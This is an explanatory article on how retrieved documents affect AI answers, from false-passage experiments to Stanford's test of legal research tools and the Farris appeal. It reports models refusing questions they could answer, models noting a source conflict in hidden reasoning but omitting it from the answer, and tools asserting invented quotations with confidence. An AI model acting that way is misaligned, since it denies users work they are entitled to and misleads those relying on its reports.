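The paper gives only the rates, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them. Llama's rates fit 48 questions, not the 49 that the paper states, so one question was probably left out. The difference hardly affects the result.

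Without documents, a model correctly answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. When two of the three passages in its prompt were false, it answered 97 billion. Given three false passages, a model asserted that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight. Some correct answers did not change, such as that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion.

The strangest result is in the first row of the table, where GPT-4o lost 28 right answers even though every passage was true. Replacing all the true passages with false ones made it lose a net 14 more, and Llama a net 7. The figure 0.568 is therefore not the share of answers that misinformation overturned.

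Part of the explanation is that Yigit-Sert selected the "clean" passages automatically, and some may not have contained the answer, even though the search used the correct answer, which a real user's search would not have. Chance may also have played a small part, because a model that gets a question right once may get it wrong the next time. The study didn't repeat the questions without documents to see how often this happened.

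### Hedged errors and confident errors

Yigit-Sert also graded the wording of each answer by hand: 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for definite. Confidence inflation is the average grade of the wrong answers under some condition, minus the average grade of the wrong answers with clean passages:

$$\text{inflation}_c = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{i \in E_c}\text{conf}_{i,c} \;-\; \frac{1}{|E_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{i \in E_{\text{clean}}}\text{conf}_{i,\text{clean}}$$

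The value was 1.165 for GPT-4o and 0.873 for Llama with one false passage, and 1.607 and 1.591 with three. The paper gives no figure for two false passages.

These increases are large for a scale that stops at 2. GPT-4o's wrong answers in the clean condition can't have averaged more than 0.393, because an increase of 1.607 would then exceed the maximum. The 28 wrong answers therefore totaled at most 11 points, so at least 17 of them had a grade of 0. By the same reasoning, at least 34 of the 42 wrong answers with three false passages had a grade above 0. Wrong answers without a hedge thus rose from at most 11 to at least 34 out of 74, a much larger change than the override rate suggests.

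Many of the errors with clean passages were probably not false statements. Yigit-Sert marked an answer wrong if it "failed to express the correct fact", so a model that said the passages didn't settle the question would have been counted as overriding its own knowledge. The false passages always contained an answer, and the models tended to assert it.

This reading depends on grades that the author alone assigned. The paper doesn't report whether the grading was blind, and a grader who knows that an answer came from false passages may well find it more assertive. The sample is also small and both models are old, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

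### Whether the documents contain an answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two American universities, gives a useful way to describe what went wrong with the clean passages. It calls a context sufficient for a question if the context supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

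By this definition, passages can be sufficient even if the answer they support is false, as when three false passages agree with each other. True passages that don't answer the question are insufficient, and so are passages that contradict each other, unless something in them settles the conflict. The text may therefore have given Yigit-Sert's models better grounds for a definite answer when all of it was false.

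To see how models behave in each case, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, of which 54.8% had sufficient context. These are the results for three leading models of 2024:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
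| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the three models when the text contained an answer, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when the text did not. GPT-4o's error rate was nearly the same in both cases. Each figure is based on only 52 or 63 examples, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. The largest fall, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, is less concerning because it was on questions whose answers change over time. A model without search is right to decline these questions, and 77.4% of them had sufficient documents.

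A second model can judge whether the context is sufficient and block the answer if it isn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgment correctly for 93% of the hand-labelled examples. But on larger sets of questions, leading models still answered 35% to 62% correctly when the context was insufficient, because they recalled the missing information or guessed well. Blocking every answer with insufficient context would discard those correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the judgment with the answering model's stated confidence.

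### What retrieved text does to uncertainty

If a false passage made a model less certain, software could catch the error by reading the model's internal numbers. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested whether this happens in three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, a paper from that year's AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They had another model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one.

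Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives each one a raw score, called a logit. The researchers treat high scores as strong evidence for a token and define the uncertainty at each step from the $K$ highest scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States is. With no context, it gave the outdated answer Joe Biden, with a top score of 30.62. When the prompt included a sentence stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave that name, with a top score of 45.28. The formula, applied to the four highest scores, gives an uncertainty of 0.038 without the sentence and 0.029 with it, so the model was more certain when it gave the invented name. A neutral prompt to think about who had won raised the uncertainty to 0.046 and led to a cautious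 reply.

The larger test had the same result. Zhou, Medina and Chawla selected questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the false passage. Uncertainty on these questions stayed as low as before or fell, although it should have risen because the passage contradicted the answer the model usually gave without it. True passages also lowered uncertainty where they corrected wrong answers, so low uncertainty could accompany either a corrected error or a new one.

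These results call for caution because the formula would register a drop in uncertainty if all the raw scores rose by the same amount, even though the probabilities would stay the same. The comparison also covers only questions on which the model followed the false passage, so it doesn't show how uncertain a model is when it doesn't follow one.

### What it does to willingness to refuse

In the other AAAI paper, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave models irrelevant documents chosen to resemble relevant ones and counted how often the models declined to answer. The table shows their results for Qwen-2.5-7B on factual questions in Chinese. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

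| Documents in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| Nine irrelevant, one supporting | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Qwen refused more often when its documents were useless, but these extra refusals almost entirely replaced right answers, and it gave nearly as many wrong answers as before. It refused 35.5% of the questions that it could usually answer on its own, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues call over-refusal.

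One supporting document among the ten reversed these effects. Refusals vanished and calibration improved. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.245 without documents, 0.325 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.079 when one of the ten was supporting. The model could evidently find a useful document among useless ones, but it was much worse at recognizing when all ten were useless and answering from its own knowledge.

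This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, whose models abstained less with documents. But the models started from very different refusal rates. Without documents, Qwen almost never refused, so its rate could hardly fall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the time. The documents also differed, since many of those Joren and colleagues used did contain an answer. In both studies, a model's willingness to answer depended heavily on whether the text seemed to offer an answer, which a false passage does just as well as a true one.

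### Newer models

The effect persists in models from 2026, although its size varies greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, the closest successor to Yigit-Sert's experiment, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B. They also used only questions that the models could answer unaided. For each multiple-choice question in psychology, economics or health, they generated an encyclopedia-style article arguing for the most tempting wrong option.

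On these questions, the models adopted the document's wrong answer more than half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Plausibility made a large difference. The models mostly rejected the false answers in FaithEval, an older test whose documents contradict common sense. The psychology documents misled the models most and also drew the fewest warnings.

It isn't obvious that a model should resist a document that contradicts its memory, since a model that always did so would be useless for questions about recent events. But a reader can reasonably expect to be told about the conflict, and Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of responses mentioned it. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which many chat products hide, and then left it out of the answer. Models that mentioned the conflict usually kept the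 right answer, but that doesn't prove that mentioning it helped, because a model that has already rejected a document has more reason to mention the conflict.

In a second test, the researchers put the false documents inside realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 more often did the work and corrected the false claim. None of the five models became consistently more careful as the stakes, the document's apparent credibility and the riskiness of the subject increased.

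When a model repeats a false statement from its prompt, it is sometimes obeying the prompt rather than being misled by it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" before a question about who directed that film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These figures include questions whose answers the models didn't know, so they don't measure how often the sentence overrode a model's own knowledge. When each model first gave its own answer and then saw the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In a smaller test, five models were told to use their own knowledge, and they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

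A user who places a statement directly before a question may well want the model to use it, so 99% is a poor measure of how easily a web page could fool the same model. Yigit-Sert's instruction to answer from the passages probably raised the override rate for the same reason. Jeripity Venkata also found that models were less likely to abandon an answer they had already given when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned its answer on 84.6% of the most obscure items and 53.8% of the most famous, which is a problem for professional research, where most questions are obscure.

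Models that can search are able to check a claim against other sources, but they seem to do so too rarely. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a small internet of 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, and let models search it freely. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first set of results. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. All the true articles were still available, but GPT-5's average number of searches and page visits rose only from 6.45 to 6.61, and stated confidence stayed high.

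The models had no prior knowledge of these invented worlds, so their errors came from failing to compare sources. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This was a small sample from one of the four worlds, but it shows that the questions were answerable. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and later models may search more thoroughly.

Invented evidence can also raise a model's belief in a false claim. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false news claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave subtly distorted claims an average of 1.94 when they stood alone. The average rose to 3.91 when the claims came with supporting evidence that another model had invented and revised over several rounds to remove obvious flaws. For blatant falsehoods, it rose from 1.19 to 2.86. Human experts judged 89.5% of the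 invented evidence credible, so a person with nothing else to go on might have believed it too.

### Sound documents, unsupported additions

An answer can also go wrong when every document is sound. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this with 300 documents of the kind a reporter might collect on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents with citations. They gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents, but ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

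The team counted anything the documents didn't support as a hallucination, even if it might be true, which is a wider definition than usual. By that standard 12 of the 40 answers contained at least one:

| Tool | Answers | With a hallucination | Hallucinations per faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

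(The paper's results section appears to swap the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. The table follows its description of the method.)

The tools mostly erred by adding interpretation rather than by inventing names and numbers, although a few answers contained made-up quotations. ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' reciprocal response to Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited. Other tools described an article as "written for a general audience" with no basis in the text.

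The tools also dropped attributions. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, so the answer sounded nearly certain when the source gave only one person's view. A keyword search wouldn't reveal the change, because the warning does appear in a genuine document. Sometimes an answer hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say by whom, so a journalist couldn't judge the source.

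These figures are rough, because one person annotated all the answers, which covered a single topic. Hagar and colleagues describe the findings as directional. NotebookLM's lead could be due to chance. If all three tools were equally prone to error, it would do at least this well about 7% of the time. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates, because the same kinds appeared in all three tools, whether they retrieved passages or, like Gemini, processed the whole collection at once.

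## The Stanford test of legal research tools

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both companies launched AI tools that answer lawyers' questions from their own databases of court opinions, statutes and commentary. The documents are genuine and professionally edited, so retrieval ought to work well, and the companies advertised it as a remedy for invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them from Stanford University, tested three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. The tests date from spring 2024, so the rates are outdated, but the errors show why retrieving genuine documents is not enough to make legal answers reliable.

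### General chatbots and case law

Four of the six researchers had already tested general chatbots in *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). They drew random samples of cases from all three levels of the federal courts and asked four chatbots about them without supplying any documents. Some questions were simple, such as whether a case was real or which court had decided it. Harder ones were about a case's holding (the court's ruling on the legal question) or how it related to another case as precedent.

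ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The chatbots did better on recent and prominent cases, which fits the argument that models err most on facts that are rare in their training text. They often accepted false premises in questions and were poor at judging their own certainty.

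Retrieval should help with much of this.

### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw, said on a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". None of the companies published test results to support these statements.

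The promises were narrower than they sounded. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes Dahn's remark in full, which shows that he was talking about made-up cases and statutes. LexisNexis' "linked" citations lead to a real document, but that document need not support the answer. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in every answer and still meet this standard. The promises covered only the first of the four checks on a citation, which are that the source exists, contains the quoted words, supports the claim and still applies.

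### The questions and the marking

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions in four categories:

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors of fair use in copyright law? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private party sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court? |
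| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | In what year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

The Stanford researchers preregistered the study by publicly filing the questions before running the test, so they couldn't pick questions they knew the tools would fail. They then pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters tool that searches how-to guides and articles instead of court opinions.

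For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction discourages the model from declining to answer, so it may have made GPT-4 look worse than it would in ordinary use.

People with legal training marked every answer by hand, first for correctness and then, if it was correct, for its sources. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A correct answer that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is grounded. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. The marks combine as follows:

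- An accurate answer is correct and grounded.
- An incomplete answer is a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct answer without the necessary citations.
- A hallucinated answer is incorrect or misgrounded.

Under this rule, one false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement is immaterial. An answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct if everything in it is true.

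Another marker graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on 85.4% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The study's kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. The marking was fairly consistent, though experts disagreed on about one answer in seven.

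### The results

The percentages below follow from the published counts, which are in brackets. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% (131) | 18% (37) | 17% (34) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% (85) | 25% (51) | 33% (66) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% (40) | 63% (128) | 17% (34) | 46% |
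| GPT-4 without documents | 49% (98) | 8% (17) | 43% (87) | 47% |

(A figure of "more than 34%" for Westlaw also circulates. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper.)

Lexis+ AI was clearly the best of the four. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it answered so few questions. When it gave a complete answer, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4.

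Westlaw gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4 did from recall alone. On textbook rules, such as the fair use factors, Westlaw hallucinated on 9 of 20 questions, GPT-4 on 1 and Lexis+ AI on none. Textbook rules appear all over the internet, so looking them up would have helped GPT-4 little. Recall was more likely to fail on questions about recent changes in the law, where GPT-4 hallucinated on 9 of 11, compared with 6 for Westlaw and 3 for Lexis+ AI.

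Part of Westlaw's problem was length. Its answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, the share of its complete answers with at least one error would have been about

$$1 - (1 - 0.206)^{350/219} \approx 0.31$$

That is 10 points above its actual rate of 21%, while Westlaw's rate was 23 points above that 21%. By this rough estimate, longer answers account for a little under half of the difference, and they also take longer to check.

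### Why it is hard to retrieve the right law

Judges make much of American law by deciding cases, and each opinion builds on earlier ones. The answer to a legal question may therefore be spread over several opinions, and a new question may have no answer yet.

In law, a text that resembles the question can easily mislead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts when they did something immoral. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. In another question, an airline asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. A lawyer would have identified the legal issue as negligence before searching, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

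A document on the right issue may still come from the wrong state or court, or a later decision may have overruled it. Lawyers look cases up in a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated them. LexisNexis's citator is Shepard's, and Westlaw's is KeyCite.

Having a citator didn't stop the tools from presenting overruled law as current. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a California rule that let police search a car for the driver's documents, although *Lopez* had overturned that rule. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. The researchers suspect that it wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case with a warning from KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the citator made these errors harder to notice, because readers didn't see the citations that would have exposed them.

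### Two wrong answers and the four checks

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision by a federal court in Virginia. The case is real, but Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote the opinion, and it was hardly notable, since it was unpublished and only one unrelated case had cited it. The search probably retrieved it because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in about 900 words.

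The source cited in this answer exists, and the answer contains no quotation to look up. But the source does not support the claim, which a reader could discover within a minute by opening the opinion and looking for the judge's name.

The other example is harder to catch. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, Lexis+ AI answered as if the standard were still in force. It comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. Courts now apply rational basis review, a test that is much easier for a state law to pass. (The researchers got this answer in a trial run, so it isn't in the results.)

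Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* for this instead of *Casey* itself. *Reynolds* is a real case that describes the *Casey* standard, and no court has overturned it, so a reader who opened it would find apparent support for the answer. The reader can catch the error only by checking whether *Casey*, the case that the rule came from, still applies. Checking *Reynolds* wouldn't reveal the problem, because Shepard's showed a positive symbol for it.

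Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, even though all three articles it cited discussed the overruling of *Casey*. One had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

### What caused the errors

All three commercial tools list the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare each list with the answer and infer what had gone wrong. They sorted the causes into four types:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
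|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and they can add up to more than 100% because a hallucination could have several causes. They are partly guesswork, because the tools don't show which passages of a document the model received.

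Westlaw gave nearly twice as many hallucinated answers as Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed to about 13 of Westlaw's errors and 16 of Lexis+ AI's, while faulty reasoning contributed to about 40 and 10, respectively. Westlaw's search was therefore probably no worse than Lexis+ AI's, and most of Westlaw's errors occurred after it had found relevant documents.

Many of Westlaw's reasoning errors were basic. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that a bank's taking possession of the collateral for a fraudulent loan does not count as the return of part of the money. Westlaw cited the case for the opposite. It also reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. Another answer said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme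 Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law.

All of these cases exist, and some of the wording is genuine. The *Second Life* phrase about "full intellectual property protection" appears in the opinion almost exactly as Westlaw gave it, so a keyword search would seem to confirm the answer. A reader has to understand who was speaking in the opinion to see that the answer is wrong.

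The tools did much better when the user's question contained a false premise. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the mistake, and GPT-4 hallucinated on only 2 of the 22 such questions. This is encouraging after the earlier study, although the two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

### What the companies objected to

Thomson Reuters' first objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. This was a fair complaint about the comparison, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. After the company granted access, the researchers found that the Westlaw tool was accurate more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as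 often.

After the update, Thomson Reuters published a reply by Dahn. He wrote that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on real customers' questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. He suggested that the study had included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

Dahn didn't name the types, but the obvious candidates are the false-premise and factual recall questions. Leaving out these 52 questions raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37% (56 of 150). Another 20 questions asked how one Supreme Court case had treated another, sometimes a century ago. Leaving those out too raises the rate to 39% (51 of 130). So unusual types of question can't explain the gap, although the remaining questions may still have been harder than a typical customer's.

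A different definition of accuracy could explain more of it. A later article, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), separates wrong references in correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and entirely wrong answers. Dahn considers only the last kind seriously risky and says it is rare. The Stanford rule counts all three alike, so a rate of 33% doesn't mean that a third of Westlaw's answers would have led a lawyer to the wrong conclusion.

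The distinction is sensible, but Dahn's argument that the milder errors do little harm assumes, as he acknowledges, that lawyers read the cited cases. He adds that even at an error rate of 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked", and the researchers agree. He and the researchers disagree about how much time the tools save once a lawyer has checked the answers, which the study didn't measure.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers used a broad definition of hallucination and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. Its article *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes the favorable comparison with Ask Practical Law AI and restates the company's promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A broad definition seems reasonable in a field where a real case can be as misleading as an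 invented one. The objection about the new version is stronger, because the study didn't test that version.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three commercial products, with 202 questions they had designed to be difficult, so the results don't estimate how often the tools erred in everyday use. They also acknowledge that they counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although such a case can be a useful starting point for research. They thought the tools could be valuable at the start of legal research, provided that lawyers didn't treat the answers as final.

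### A comparison with lawyers

LLRX (2026) advises caution with the Stanford study because it seems to describe older versions of the products. No independent retest of the two companies' current research tools appears to have come out in 2026. LexisNexis' *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* describes tests of citation accuracy and grounding, but the company ran them itself. The false quotations from Westlaw's CoCounsel in *United States v. Farris* show that errors still occur.

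The closest thing to a successor to the Stanford test is *VLAIR* (2025), a report on legal research by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search answered the questions, as did lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

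The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. For accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialist products between 78% and 81%. Alexi gives the lawyers' figure as 71%. But the specialist products scored an average of six points more than ChatGPT for their sources.

These percentages are shares of the available points, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of answers were free of errors. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%. A correct, well-presented answer that cited superseded law could still get two of the three points for its sources, for a total of about 87%. The Stanford researchers would probably have marked it as hallucinated.

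The lawyers also lost points for being brief. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations, because they left out most of the exceptions. But they had fewer scores of zero than the AI products and were better at understanding what a question was about. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized these as terms from finance and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if the question were about real estate.

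Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are absent from Vals AI's legal research report, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore make legal AI products as a group look better than they are, since a company with poor results has more reason to withdraw. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

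### No credit for a material hallucination

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for law firms, released a benchmark in 2026 that tests models on longer pieces of work. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task based on a fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The model has to read eight contracts and other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo must meet all 57 marking criteria to pass.

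Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 unpublished tasks from 24 areas of law. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that the best model completed 14.2% of the tasks at launch in July 2026. Harvey had found that hallucinations strongly affect which outputs lawyers prefer, so a revised version now also checks each piece of work against the task's documents. Any hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance reduces the score for that task to zero. Three language models mark the work.

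These are some of the results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* as of December 2026, which are not comparable with those from July:

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
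| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

The scores are low mainly because a model must meet many criteria to complete a task. A model that met each criterion 94.4% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 57 in the software task about 4% of the time.

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the table but had more than fifty times as many material hallucinations as Astra for Law 6.2. A partner who judged the work by how thoroughly it covered the issues would probably prefer Muse Spark, whose average document contained one or two seriously misleading statements.

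Astra for Law 6.2 had about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks, so hallucinations can account for only a small part of its failures, which were mostly missed criteria. Its hallucination rate is much lower than those of the 2024 tools, but the tasks are different. LAB-AA's hallucination check compares the work with a fixed set of client documents, whereas a legal research tool has to find the law and determine whether it still applies.

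## United States v. Farris and the record of false citations in court

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug-trafficking case in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied a sentencing increase for leading others in the crime. Farris appealed the increase. On 3 April 2026, three judges of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, published an opinion that dealt only with his lawyer and left the appeal undecided. The opinion, *United States v. Farris* (2026), is an unusually full account of how false statements from an AI tool get into a court filing. The judges identified the tool, learned how the lawyer had used it, and compared each false statement with the real source.

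### An appeal drafted with CoCounsel

The court had appointed Steven Howe to represent Farris at public expense. Howe told the judges that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the main brief. He then worked in the same file for six hours, and he prepared the reply brief the same way.

The main brief contained three quotations that don't exist, and it misdescribed two precedents:

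| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the Sentencing Guidelines | A sentence says that mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant | The commentary has no such sentence |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase because "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient" | The quotation is false, and the court upheld the increase |
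| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court struck down an increase for lack of evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone | The quotation is false. The defendant had conceded that he directed and supervised others, and the court ruled on a counting method that had no bearing on Farris |

The reply brief repeated the quotations from *Washington* and *Anthony*. The error about *Washington* was the most serious, because it presented a precedent for the prosecution as one for Farris. Judges who trusted the brief would have believed that their own court had reversed a similar increase.

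The main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the judges suspicious. When they looked up the citations, they couldn't find the three quotations. They then searched for the same or similar wording elsewhere, in case Howe had attached genuine quotations to the wrong sources, and found nothing. On 23 February they ordered him to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether that person had used AI, and how he had checked the citations. If Howe had pasted the text into a new document, the judges would have had only the quotations to alert them.

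Howe admitted all of it. He said that his office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, that he was unfamiliar with it, and that he had never before used it this way for an appeal. Nobody had disciplined him in his 40-year career. He accepted full responsibility for failing to review the draft properly.

The judges faulted Howe under lawyers' existing duties, without needing a special rule about AI. The duty of competence includes keeping up with relevant technology, and together with the duty of candor it requires lawyers to verify the citations and legal claims they submit. Lawyers must also supervise their staff, and the judges found that Howe had left too much of the supervision of the AI's work to his staff. Using a tool from a trusted legal publisher didn't excuse him, and the judges cited the Stanford test on that point. The fact that all the authorities were real didn't excuse him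 either.

The court did not fine Howe, but it denied him pay for the appeal and removed him from the case. The judges also sent the opinion to their chief judge, who can start disciplinary proceedings, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. The court locked the old briefs, and a new lawyer has to write new ones, so Farris, who had no part in the errors, has to wait longer to learn whether his sentence stands.

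### Why a false quotation from a real case is hard to notice

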